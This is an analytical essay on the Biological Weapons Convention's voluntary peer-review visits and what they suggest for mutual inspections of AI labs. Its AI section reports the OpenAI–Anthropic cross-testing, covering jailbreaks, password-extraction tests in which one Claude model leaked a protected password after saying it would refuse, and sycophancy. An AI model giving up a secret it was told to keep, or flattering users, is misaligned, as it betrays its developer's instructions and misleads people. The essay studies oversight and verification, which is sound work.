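# The Biological Weapons Convention's peer-review exercises as a model for mutual inspections of AI labs

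## Why states began reviewing one another's biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological and toxin weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its membership is close to universal. Kiribati became the 189th state party, or country bound by the treaty, in May 2025, according to *Trust & Verify* (2025), the newsletter of the verification research group VERTIC. Unlike the main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, the BWC has no system for checking whether its members comply. Since 2013 a few states have tried to fill part of that gap with voluntary peer-review exercises, in which they invite officials and scientists from other countries to look over their laboratories, laws and safety rules. The host largely sets the terms.

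A similar problem now arises with AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop the most capable AI models. Governments and rival labs want some assurance about what happens inside them, but the labs have secrets to protect.

### A ban that turns on purpose

Under Article I of the treaty, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery for using such agents in war. No germ is illegal in itself, so a culture of anthrax can be lawful in a vaccine-testing laboratory but unlawful in a weapons programme, and the fermenters, freeze-dryers and high-containment rooms may be identical in both. Military defence makes the distinction harder, since a ministry that wants to protect its soldiers against anthrax has to keep some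 and work with it. Quantity is also a weak guide, because a competent technician can grow a large stock from a single vial. Visitors to a microbiology institute therefore have to judge what the work is for, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh enriched uranium.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention but violated it by running a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after the treaty took effect in 1975.

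In 1994 the states parties created the Ad Hoc Group, which drafted a legally binding protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, the analyst Richard Guthrie calls those negotiations the most notable of several inconclusive attempts to strengthen the treaty. According to María J. Espona's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, nearly a decade of stalemate followed.

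### The yearly forms and their limits

The treaty has confidence-building measures (CBMs) in place of verification. These are a set of forms that each state party should submit every year. Form A covers research centres, laboratories and national biodefence programmes, and Form E covers laws and regulations. States send the forms to the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat in Geneva, which has four full-time posts.

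Only 54% of states parties submitted forms in 2023, which Espona notes was an improvement on earlier years. Some submissions are incomplete, and some are inconsistent with one another. The support unit has no mandate to assess the forms, and outsiders cannot do so in its place because some states do not make theirs public. *BWC confidence building measures*, which draws on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from BWC delegations, lists much the same weaknesses: low participation, doubts about accuracy, little analysis and restricted access.

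Fuller participation would help, but it would not fix the main defect, which is that states write their own confidence-building measure (CBM) declarations. A government with a secret programme would leave it out, and no official body is responsible for checking the declarations against the facilities themselves. Several of the later peer-review exercises set out to do this, at least for sites that the host had already declared.

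### The French proposal of 2011

By 2011 several governments wanted to make progress without reopening the quarrel over the protocol. The year before, Canada had suggested that states assess compliance through declarations about their national measures, and Switzerland and the Czech Republic later joined it. France instead suggested peer review at the Seventh Review Conference, one of the meetings held roughly every five years to review the treaty. It submitted a three-page working paper, *A peer review mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2011), to start a debate rather than for adoption. The paper credits many of its ideas to an article by Richard Lennane, then head of the Implementation Support Unit.

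Under the proposal, a review would begin only when a state asked for one. That state and its reviewers would agree on the form and scope in advance. A team of government-appointed experts, possibly with someone from the support unit, would then study the state's written statements and perhaps visit the country. They would apply standards based on what the parties had already agreed at their meetings between review conferences. Afterwards, the reviewed state would decide whether to publish the report and what follow-up to allow. France was willing to start with a small group of interested states, and suggested that only participants see the reports, as an incentive to join.

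France borrowed the idea from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that has worked against money laundering since 1989. Its members wrote recommendations and then reviewed one another's rules against them, and France credited the reviews with helping states put the recommendations into practice. The comparison is reasonable because both fields rely mostly on national laws and regulators. But the Task Force also publishes its evaluations and publicly lists countries with serious failings, and banks treat those countries with more caution. France's scheme left out this pressure and let the host control publication and follow-up, which France presented as a strength because it would protect national sovereignty.

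France also expected the reviews to leave out Articles I and II, which contain the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing stocks or turn them to peaceful use. Reviewers would look at legislation, biosecurity (keeping pathogens from theft and misuse), codes of conduct for scientists and operational planning. Yet France argued that the mechanism would help to allay doubts about non-compliance. These positions are in some tension, because a country can have an excellent law on storing pathogens and still run a weapons programme in breach of it. Some later hosts went further than the proposal and invited visitors to judge whether a particular laboratory complied with the treaty.

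### What UNIDIR took from other bodies

UNIDIR followed up with a full-length study funded by the French government, James Revill's *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2013). The study took its definition of peer review from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that has long used the method. In this sense, which has little to do with refereeing journal articles, peer review means that states systematically examine another state's performance to help it improve its policies and meet agreed standards.

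Revill compared five existing schemes:

- the African Union's reviews of its members' governance
- the OECD's reviews of aid donors
- the Financial Action Task Force
- the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of nuclear regulators
- the "stress tests" of the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group

Peer-review schemes differ in detail, but Revill found common elements. The reviewed state supplies baseline information, often through a questionnaire. A team of peers assesses it against an agreed standard, allowing for national circumstances, and asks the state to clear up ambiguities. Many schemes add site visits and staff interviews. Revill stresses that such reviews "are not inspections or audits". Their influence comes from peer pressure, and he judged it strongest where outsiders find the review credible, some follow-up is built in and the results are public. France had left follow-up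 and publication to the host's discretion.

Revill's own design for the BWC was modular. Every participating state would take a basic package on national legislation, and more ambitious states could add modules on export controls, laboratory safety, disease detection and so on. They could also add visits to key facilities, at sites they selected themselves. The reviewers and the reviewed state would then work towards an agreed report, with a timetable for fixing any serious failings, and present it to a meeting of all the parties. Revill included this last step to generate pressure, and it is tougher than anything in the French paper.

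He lists the fact that peer review is not verification as both an advantage and a disadvantage. It could lead governments tired of the protocol dispute to accept peer review and those that wanted real verification to reject it.

### Peer review, verification, mutual inspection and audit

BWC states have never agreed on a definition of a peer-review exercise. Espona's working definition is an event at which one or more states invite others to assess selected parts of how they carry out the treaty. She classes it as a voluntary transparency initiative, a term for any non-binding step states take to show others what they are doing.

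Verification means agreed procedures, usually binding, for checking whether a party keeps its commitments. Under a draft that BWC negotiators have been working on since 2025, verification methods should be able to produce credible evidence "of compliance or non-compliance". That is a high standard. A host that chooses the site, the topic and the guests may well produce evidence of compliance, but it has every opportunity to avoid producing evidence of non-compliance.

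In most BWC exercises, one country hosted visitors from many others, and the visiting countries did not have to host a visit in return, so the inspections were not mutual. The exception was the 2015 exercise run by Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, in which experts from the three countries assessed one another's CBM forms and then visited facilities in all three.

In a third-party audit, an outside body inspects the host instead of the host itself or one of its peers. For example, a certification firm might check a factory against ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. The auditor has no laboratory of its own to open for inspection in return, and it need not be a competitor of the company it examines.

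### The six exercises

States have held six peer-review exercises under the BWC.

| Host | Date | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| France | 4–6 December 2013 | Biosafety and biosecurity; export control |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands (Benelux) | June–November 2015 | Military biodefence research; legislation; biosafety and biosecurity |
| Germany | 2–4 August 2016 | Military biodefence research at one institute in Munich |
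| Morocco | 9–11 May 2017 | Biosafety and biosecurity, including the handling of pathogens |
| Georgia | 14–15 November 2018 | Research at one public-health laboratory in Tbilisi |
| Kyrgyzstan | 16–18 August 2022 | Legislation; biosafety and biosecurity; international cooperation |

Espona wrote in 2024 that the Kyrgyz exercise was the most recent, and there is no sign that any state has held one since. By her count, 43 states parties have taken part in at least one exercise, under a quarter of the membership.

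Besides the six, states tried other voluntary transparency initiatives in those years. In 2016 Canada, Chile, Ghana, Mexico and the United States held what they called an implementation review, in which they exchanged reports in an agreed format and visited capitals and facilities. A group of Latin American states and Spain organised visits on laboratory safety, including to 20 laboratories in Ecuador in 2015.

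### Voluntary visits and the Working Group in December 2026

Supporters of these exercises have struggled to win official endorsement, partly because several states doubt the value of a review that the host controls. In 2016 thirteen states asked the Eighth Review Conference to encourage more countries to organise or join voluntary initiatives, but the final document did not include the proposed wording. In 2022 France and a group of partners proposed a standing platform where states could compare experiences and compile the lessons.

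The Ninth Review Conference, held that year, set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to all states parties. Its seven topics include transparency and, separately, compliance and verification, and voluntary visits come up under both. The group's Brazilian chair submitted the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025) in October 2025. Its transparency section recommends that states consider additional voluntary measures at their own expense. The support unit would keep a repository of the lessons, much as France had wanted. The draft does not mention peer-review exercises by name, though they are clearly voluntary measures of this kind, and it repeats that voluntary activities are no substitute for verification.

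The verification section gives visits a different purpose. It provides for a new working group to develop possibly binding verification measures, including on-site ones. In the meantime, it encourages states to try such measures voluntarily, in cooperation with industry, and to report what they learn. A visit of that kind would be practice for verification, a more ambitious aim than France had in 2011.

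Delegates reworked the transparency section in August 2026, so the October wording is only a guide to the current text. Peru's delegate, who led the talks on the section, told the meeting that the compromise was an attempt to capture proposals on "transparency measures and exercises", according to the United Nations machine transcript of the session. Iran and the United States asked for more time. By the afternoon, delegates had agreed to the whole section in an updated version, Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The support unit calculated that delegates had by then accepted 93.5% of the full report, formally or informally.

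That figure overstates the progress made, because agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional and lapses if the report as a whole fails. The Group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. States remain far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials and technology, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Group has already missed one deadline, when its December 2025 session ended without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes.

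UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists the tenth session for 7–11 December 2026, the group's last five working days before its mandate runs out. If delegates adopt a report, the Tenth Review Conference will decide on it in 2027. Even then, the October wording would not require any state to open a laboratory to anyone.

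## How a peer-review exercise works and how much it proves

Peer-review exercises have come to follow fairly regular steps as hosts have borrowed from one another, though no treaty text says how to run one. The host chooses its peers, sets the scope, gives them documents, lets them visit its facilities and receives a report, which it may or may not act on. The most detailed examples are the Benelux exercise of 2015, the 2016 visit to a German military institute in Munich and the 2018 visit to a public-health laboratory in Tbilisi.

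### Choosing the peers

Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands reviewed each other. Each formed a team from its departments of defence, public health and foreign affairs, and no outsiders took part. Most of these experts had helped to write their own country's CBM forms, Espona notes, so they knew from experience where such forms tend to lack detail. The only mutual exercise so far was among close allies, who had little reason to suspect one another.

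In May 2016 Germany's foreign ministry invited all the states parties to Munich. It received many applications and limited the group to 20 for lack of space, taking regional balance into account. The visitors came from countries including Algeria, Indonesia, Norway and the United States. In July 2018 Georgia also invited every state party, and Germany paid the travel costs of those who asked. Seventeen states sent 19 experts and diplomats to Tbilisi. Three observers from the European Union's diplomatic service, the treaty's support unit and King's College London joined them.

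Open invitations make it harder for a host to limit the exercise to friendly states, but the suspicious governments that most need convincing can still stay away.

### Scope and documents

The Benelux countries built their exercise around CBM Forms A and E, which cover laboratories and laws. Starting in June 2015, experts from each country assessed the other two countries' forms on paper. They then met to clear up ambiguities, and in November they visited a defence laboratory in Brussels, two health institutes in Luxembourg and two research institutes in the Netherlands. The aim was to check whether the forms matched what the organisers called the "on-site reality".

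This exercise came closer than the other five to a systematic check of a declaration. The three countries judged one another's biosafety standards adequate, noticed some differences in their approaches to biosecurity, and received detailed comments on their forms. But they did not publish the papers from the written phase, so outsiders cannot tell whether the visits revealed any errors.

Germany and Georgia each limited their exercise to a single site. Germany had declared five biodefence facilities in 2016 and opened one of them, the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology, its main centre for medical biodefence. Visitors could compare the site with the declaration, which listed 65 staff, 1,325 square metres of laboratories and the pathogens under study. Only 67 square metres were at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the high-containment standard for agents that can cause severe or fatal disease.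 Georgia gave visitors similar information, including floor areas, funding sources and satellite images of the site.

### Two days in Munich

*Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (2016), by Filippa Lentzos, gives the fullest account of any exercise. Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, attended the Munich visit as an independent observer.

Germany had planned for a visiting team of four biologists and six expert observers, and a monitoring team of ten. The monitors, mostly diplomats and policy staff, followed the exercise and heard briefings on law and policy. On the day, two monitors switched to the laboratory tour, so 12 visitors went round in two groups of six.

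The rules let visitors examine rooms and equipment, ask to see documents up to the "restricted" level of secrecy, submit written questions and interview staff. Visitors could also have the escorts take photographs, which the hosts kept, and check the site's coordinates by GPS. But the institute's staff decided on access case by case. They could refuse it on grounds of national security, safety, privacy, unpublished results or work in progress, though they promised to explain any refusal and offer an alternative.

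Each group walked through roughly 60 rooms in about an hour. The first door Lentzos's group tried was locked, so an escort was sent for the key, and the room turned out to be an ordinary storeroom. Visitors could not enter four rooms because workers were removing asbestos from the building. The hosts had covered the nameplates on the doors and taken the names off military uniforms to protect personal data. One visitor asked why a room without a safety cabinet had a BSL-2 laboratory sign, and the guide replied that the institute labelled such rooms that way to keep its options open.

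Afterwards one group went back to the laboratories, where the guide opened refrigerators and showed them a lab notebook. The other group chose to stay in the meeting room and ask for paperwork on the oversight of risky research, new projects and exports. The next morning two visitors put on protective suits and entered the BSL-3 laboratory while the rest watched through a window and on a monitor.

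The visitors conducted no formal interviews, asked for no photographs and didn't use the GPS. Germany had modelled these tools on chemical weapons inspections, and the visitors felt that using them would be out of place in what Lentzos calls a goodwill gesture. One group asked for the laboratory's safety incident report but never received it. They attributed this to an oversight or a lack of time, and assumed they would have got the report if they had pressed. They may well be right, but guests who feel obliged to be polite won't pursue some things that an inspector with a mandate would, and the host benefits without having to refuse anything.

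### What the visitors concluded

The Munich visitors had an hour without their hosts to agree on an assessment. The institute's collection included more than 400 strains of anthrax, and one visitor remarked that the types of pathogen there made misuse possible. Others answered that they had seen no sign of work on a weapon or a means of delivery. The woman leading the discussion declined to write "full compliance" because the team had not seen everything. The visitors wrote instead that their hosts' cooperation had reassured them that all the institute's activities had peaceful or protective purposes. They also noted that one senior staff member was in charge of research projects, safety and security, which could be a conflict of interest, and that the access controls on the strain collection were not state of the art.

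More was at stake in Tbilisi. The United States had paid for the Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research as part of its programme to secure dangerous materials in former Soviet states, and a small US Army research unit still rented space there. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia was by 2018 accusing the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in neighbouring countries, especially Georgia. Georgia wanted the visit to show that the centre complied with the treaty.

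Four experts with high-containment experience entered the BSL-3 laboratory, while the others looked over the warehouses, incinerator, generators and water tanks. According to Georgia and Germany's working paper *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), which contains the visitors' report, the team had access to every area, including the American unit's rooms. The visitors wrote that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". They limited this conclusion to what 22 people saw at one site in two days.

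The organisers stress that a Malaysian expert drafted the report and that the hosts took no part in the drafting. But the rules of the visit let the hosts propose amendments to correct facts or protect national interests, and gave Georgia control over the report's distribution (Lentzos 2018, *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia*). The rules also required the summary to include any dissenting views, which was a useful safeguard.

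Georgia opened the first briefing to the press, and more than a dozen journalists came. The deputy foreign minister told them that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda". When the hosts invited questions, nobody asked any, and many of the officials on the team could not have done so in front of cameras. A public event like this may be good diplomacy, but it makes awkward questions harder to ask.

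### Advice and follow-up

Hosts have also received practical advice, and this part of the record depends less on trust. Visitors to Morocco in 2017 recommended creating a list of dangerous materials, a body to coordinate the ministries involved and a national programme for carrying out the treaty. A year later, Morocco's National Institute of Hygiene and the US State Department held a two-day seminar to turn the recommendations into an action plan. In Kyrgyzstan, the peers helped with a draft biosafety law, although a planned visit to a city laboratory never took place, according to Espona.

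In France's 2013 pilot, experts from nine countries agreed that the format was useful for transparency and for improving national rules, but some doubted its wider value and wanted formal verification instead. Espona could not establish how far hosts later close the gaps that their visitors find, because the exercises included no way to measure this. Morocco's seminar is the clearest case of follow-up, but the published record does not go beyond the plan.

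### The objections and the organisers' replies

Most of the criticism concerns the host's control over scope, visitors and access. In a study that Espona cites, a delegate from one state party told researchers at Johns Hopkins University that this control makes the resulting assurance "largely illusory". Iran warned in 2013 of a "false sense of assurance" about how states carry out the treaty. Cuba argued in 2022 that a completely voluntary exercise cannot be used to assess any state's implementation.

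The organisers concede much of this. Georgia and Germany wrote that peer review is no substitute for verification, and a German official told the Munich visitors that such exercises are not necessarily a clear indication of compliance, though they can add to confidence. Advocates also defend the loose format. According to BWPP, a civil-society project that follows the treaty, they left the scope open so that countries with different laws and laboratories could adapt it. These replies are fair, but they don't fully answer Iran's worry, which is about the people who read the report afterwards. More people will see a headline about a clean visit than the disclaimer, and Georgia invited them to treat the visit as proof by saying that it aimed to demonstrate compliance.

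In December 2018 Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the Tbilisi exercise's findings as a "superficial report" by "anonymous international experts", according to Agenda.ge's *Russia grills NATO, US for supporting Georgia* (2018). The organisers could answer that they had invited every state party, including Russia, and had opened the whole site. Russia had declined the invitation before the visit, according to a US embassy statement that The Messenger, a Tbilisi newspaper, printed in October. The word "anonymous" has some basis, since the working paper lists the visitors' countries but not their names. The team also included an American, although it was reviewing a US Army unit as part of the exercise.

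Georgia later refused to let Russia conduct its own visit but offered Russian experts a place in a future multinational exercise. According to Caucasus Watch's *Georgia to allow Russian experts access to Lugar Center, Russia protests again*, Russia's foreign ministry welcomed Georgia's willingness to admit its experts but renewed its protests. Georgia has not hosted a second exercise.

It is harder to tell which exercise a Russian diplomatic note of 10 October 2018 was about. Espona quotes the note as complaining that an exercise created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency", and says it criticised the exercise's procedure, objectives and achievements, but does not name the exercise. The Tbilisi visit took place five weeks after the note, so Russia cannot have been responding to its results. Tbilisi is still the most likely target, because the invitation had gone out in July and the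 dispute over the Lugar Center was then at its height. But the reference to achievements would fit an exercise that had already happened, such as Munich or Morocco, and it is not clear from the public record which one Russia meant.

China objected in 2022 that voluntary initiatives should contribute to a binding verification protocol and not get in its way. It had sent experts to both the French and the Moroccan exercises, so it does not seem to oppose the format itself. Lentzos has proposed that states use voluntary visits to gain experience and train people in biological inspection, then bring the practice into a legally binding mechanism. Six exercises have not yet produced such a mechanism, and whether visits lead to one or become a comfortable substitute for it depends on politics.

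### What a clean report is worth

A small calculation shows how much host control matters. All the figures in it are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible hosts are cheating, that honest hosts always pass a review, and that cheats control access well enough to pass 95% of the time. If all 1,000 are reviewed, 900 honest hosts and 95 cheats receive clean reports. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a host is cheating only from 10% to about 9.5% (95 out of 995).

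If the visitors choose what they see and a cheat then passes only 40% of the time, 40 cheats and 900 honest hosts pass. The chance that a host that passed is cheating falls to about 4.3%.

A state's invitation can also be evidence that it is complying, even before the visit. Suppose that out of 900 honest states and 100 cheats, half the honest states volunteer but only 10% of the cheats do. That leaves 450 honest volunteers and 10 cheats, so the chance that a volunteer is cheating is about 2.2%, compared with 10% for all the states.

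| Evidence (invented figures) | Cheats remaining | Honest hosts remaining | Chance that a host is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Clean report, host controls access | 95 | 900 | 9.5% |
| Clean report, visitors choose | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |
| Invitation alone | 10 | 450 | 2.2% |

On these numbers, volunteering is stronger evidence than either kind of visit. Its strength depends on the ratio between the rates at which honest states and cheats volunteer. If 5% of honest states and 1% of cheats volunteered, which is closer to the handful of states that have actually hosted, the answer would still be 2.2%.

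An invitation is weaker evidence of honesty once hosting becomes routine. When few states host, a cheat can decline to host without attracting notice, but once most do, declining looks suspicious, so cheats have a reason to volunteer too. If 95% of honest states and 90% of cheats send invitations, an invitation lowers the chance that a state is cheating only from 10% to about 9.5%. If the practice spread, hosting would therefore be much less reassuring than it was from the first hosts, although a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

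The example's assumptions are also in tension, because cheats hold back from volunteering for fear of discovery, and a cheat who expects to pass 95% of the time has little to fear and might as well volunteer. The 2.2% is therefore plausible only where visits carry some real risk for the host. The calculation also assumes that a visit checks the host as a whole, but the visits to Munich and Tbilisi each covered a single site. A government with a secret programme in one building can open another that is innocent, and would then pass close to 100% of the time.

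### Templates and samples

Proposals for reform are meant to limit the host's choices. Espona suggests that states draw up templates for reviews of particular topics. Each template would set the review's focus, steps and objectives, and the criteria for what the host must reveal, including on visits, to a group of observers from all regions. Ideally all the parties would agree on the templates, but a few like-minded states could start using them first. Standard templates would make the exercises comparable, which they hardly are now, and make it easier to notice when a host had left something out. Hosts would still volunteer, and they would still choose the building unless a template covered site selection.

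In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) identify similar problems: uneven participation, high costs, political sensitivities and the lack of a standard method. They want visitors to collect samples and data as well as look around. The methods permitted in Munich and Tbilisi did not include taking samples.

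The paper lists many samples that visitors could take. They could swab centrifuges, freezers, door handles and hard-to-clean cracks and vents, and they could sample stored cultures, wastewater, air and dust. More intrusively, they could test the blood or saliva of staff for antibodies, which may reveal past exposure to a pathogen. Analysts would then compare the results with the work that the laboratory had declared. A PCR test quickly finds DNA that the analysts have chosen to look for, such as that of the plague bacterium. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect organisms that they were not looking for.

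Records can be as useful as swabs as evidence. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confronted Iraq with documents showing that it had imported far more growth medium for microbes than civilian use could explain. The documents were not proof, but Iraq eventually admitted under this pressure that it had had a biological weapons programme. The inspectors had evidence that the host had not chosen to give them, which a voluntary visit tends to lack.

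Sampling would make cheating harder, because a cheat would have to scrub a laboratory of traces as well as tidy it. That should lower the 95% in the worked example. But sampling is better at finding an undeclared organism than an undeclared purpose. Traces of anthrax in the Munich institute, for example, would only confirm what Germany had already declared. Sampling could also produce false alarms, so an honest host might no longer always pass, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

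For these reasons, Stiefel and colleagues propose starting small. Non-governmental groups would run pilot visits with companies or universities to find out which data are enough to understand a laboratory's work without exposing its intellectual property. Meanwhile, governments would try out sampling within the peer reviews they already hold. Stiefel and colleagues also want to use the pilots to study how to reward laboratories that take part and put pressure on those that do not.

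## Mutual reviews of AI labs that have been tried or proposed

As of December 2026, no published proposal appears to use the BWC's peer-review exercises as a template for AI labs. Writers on AI governance discuss the treaty mostly as a warning about agreements without verification. The closest things to mutual review in AI developed independently of the BWC exercises. Two labs have tested each other's models, government institutes have tested models together, and a few authors have proposed that the United States and China inspect each other's labs or data centres.

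### The BWC in writing about AI

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, including the BWC, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chemical weapons treaty. Its main lesson from the BWC is that an agreement needs verification. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, and Western intelligence agencies learned its scope from two defectors, who left in 1989 and 1992. The paper blames the treaty's reliance on self-reporting and concludes that AI agreements will need strong checks such as on-site inspections and continuous monitoring. It describes the CBM forms but not the peer-review exercises, so it does not consider whether voluntary visits would be better than nothing.

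Their other cases complicate the lesson. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors later confirmed the violation. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining a treaty with much stronger inspection powers than the BWC's. In both the Soviet and the Iranian cases, the first warning came from people outside the treaty system, but only the IAEA had inspectors who could follow it up.

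The treaty's history also shows how commercial secrecy can block inspections. US drug companies lobbied against the BWC protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That paper proposes an international AI agency but leaves trial inspections of data centres to a late phase, noting that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model inspection agreement. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more intrusion if they think AI is more dangerous.

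An earlier publication, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), borrowed the idea of confidence-building measures in general. It reported on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, had organised. The participants suggested crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, and joint red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. They liked such measures because they are voluntary, can start small and may grow into formal rules. Some supporters of the BWC exercises hope the exercises will develop in the same way. The proceedings mistakenly count the BWC among treaties with third-party verification, so they are a poor source of lessons from that treaty.

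An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests using AI within the BWC itself, to help states draft their declarations, while leaving judgements about compliance to people.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Staff from both OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the 2023 proceedings. In the summer of 2025 the companies tried something close to joint red teaming, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results that August.

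OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. It accessed the Claude models through a public API, the interface that paying customers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

One group of tests checked whether a model would keep a secret its developer had told it to protect. In the easier version, the Claude models and OpenAI's o3 resisted every attempt to extract a password. In another example, a Claude model recognised the trick in its reasoning, explained that it would not comply, and then printed the password anyway. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many false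 statements but made them less useful.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini broadly in line with its own models, but had concerns about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model except o3.

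These tests were harder on the host than most BWC visits, because the visiting company chose the questions, wrote the report and criticised a competitor's product by name. OpenAI thought it had benefited, because some of Anthropic's tests covered situations, such as whistleblowing, that were outside OpenAI's usual research.

But the comparisons between companies are rough. OpenAI's staff had developed some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then used them on Claude, which may have had different weaknesses. Errors by the automatic grader also affected one of the jailbreak results. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, and noted that it had designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the failure rates do not measure how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

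The companies also shared few secrets with each other. The models were already on sale, so a competitor could have run many of the tests without an invitation. For that reason, as *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out, evaluating a public model generally puts little intellectual property at risk. The real concessions were relaxing safeguards and agreeing to publish. The tests did not cover how either company trained its models, guarded them from theft or used unreleased ones internally. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had already launched a newer model, GPT-5. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses, but this was its own assessment.

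The companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. They nearly reached another deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage. A willingness to test public models once is therefore weak evidence that two competitors would agree to a standing arrangement.

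### Governments and outside reviewers

Government AI institutes have also tested models together, though they have not inspected one another. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes, which did not include China. In the network's first joint exercise, experts led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, whether it made things up, and its performance in several languages. According to the US Commerce Department's announcement, small differences in method could affect the results. Later rounds covered more languages and also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

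This work is more like calibrating instruments than inspecting a lab. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the institutes needed no special access from Meta. Shared methods would still matter in a mutual inspection, because two governments that measure the same model differently will argue about the measurement before they discuss the model.

The evaluation group METR has reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. In BWC terms, these reports are declarations and METR is an outside examiner. The reviews are one-way because METR has no advanced models of its own for Anthropic to review.

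Outside reviewers also need the host's permission to publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what external evaluators can release. Companies have good reason to check a draft for confidential details, but that doesn't justify letting them remove embarrassing conclusions. Readers who see only the final text cannot easily tell which kind of edit a company has made. Georgia's influence over the report on the Tbilisi visit raised the same problem.

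### Inspectors inside each other's labs

In 2024, *The GPT Dilemma* raised the idea that states might inspect each other's data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It did not work out a scheme, and cautioned that inspectors would struggle to confirm whether a particular model was inside a weapon.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes "whole-lab inspection" to enforce an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and could use AI systems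 to search this material for violations.

If the two countries had agreed to restrict the use of AI to design better AI, inspectors could pick out the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were forbidden research. They could also monitor how long AI agents worked without supervision and prevent the agents from starting training runs. AI Frontiers argues that none of this needs new technology, because companies already keep detailed logs and inspectors would mostly need permission to read them.

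One objection to mutual inspections is that each side would be handing its trade secrets to its main competitor. The commentary responds that states can already steal these secrets easily, so inspections would add little to what China and the United States can already learn about each other's labs. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on company message boards. Spies can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or tamper with equipment before it is delivered.

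That is a fair argument against treating secrecy as an absolute bar, but it does not show that the extra loss would be small. Stealing code takes time and may fail, whereas inspectors with read-only access cannot alter a system but can study all of its code from the start and learn how it works. Delay also has value. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

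A working slowdown would make such a lead less valuable, which helps the case for inspections, but the lead would matter again if the agreement collapsed. AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, though Russia stopped admitting inspectors in 2022. A warhead count goes out of date and doesn't help anyone build a better missile, whereas knowledge of a rival's training methods would remain useful after inspections ended. A country might therefore join, learn what it could and leave.

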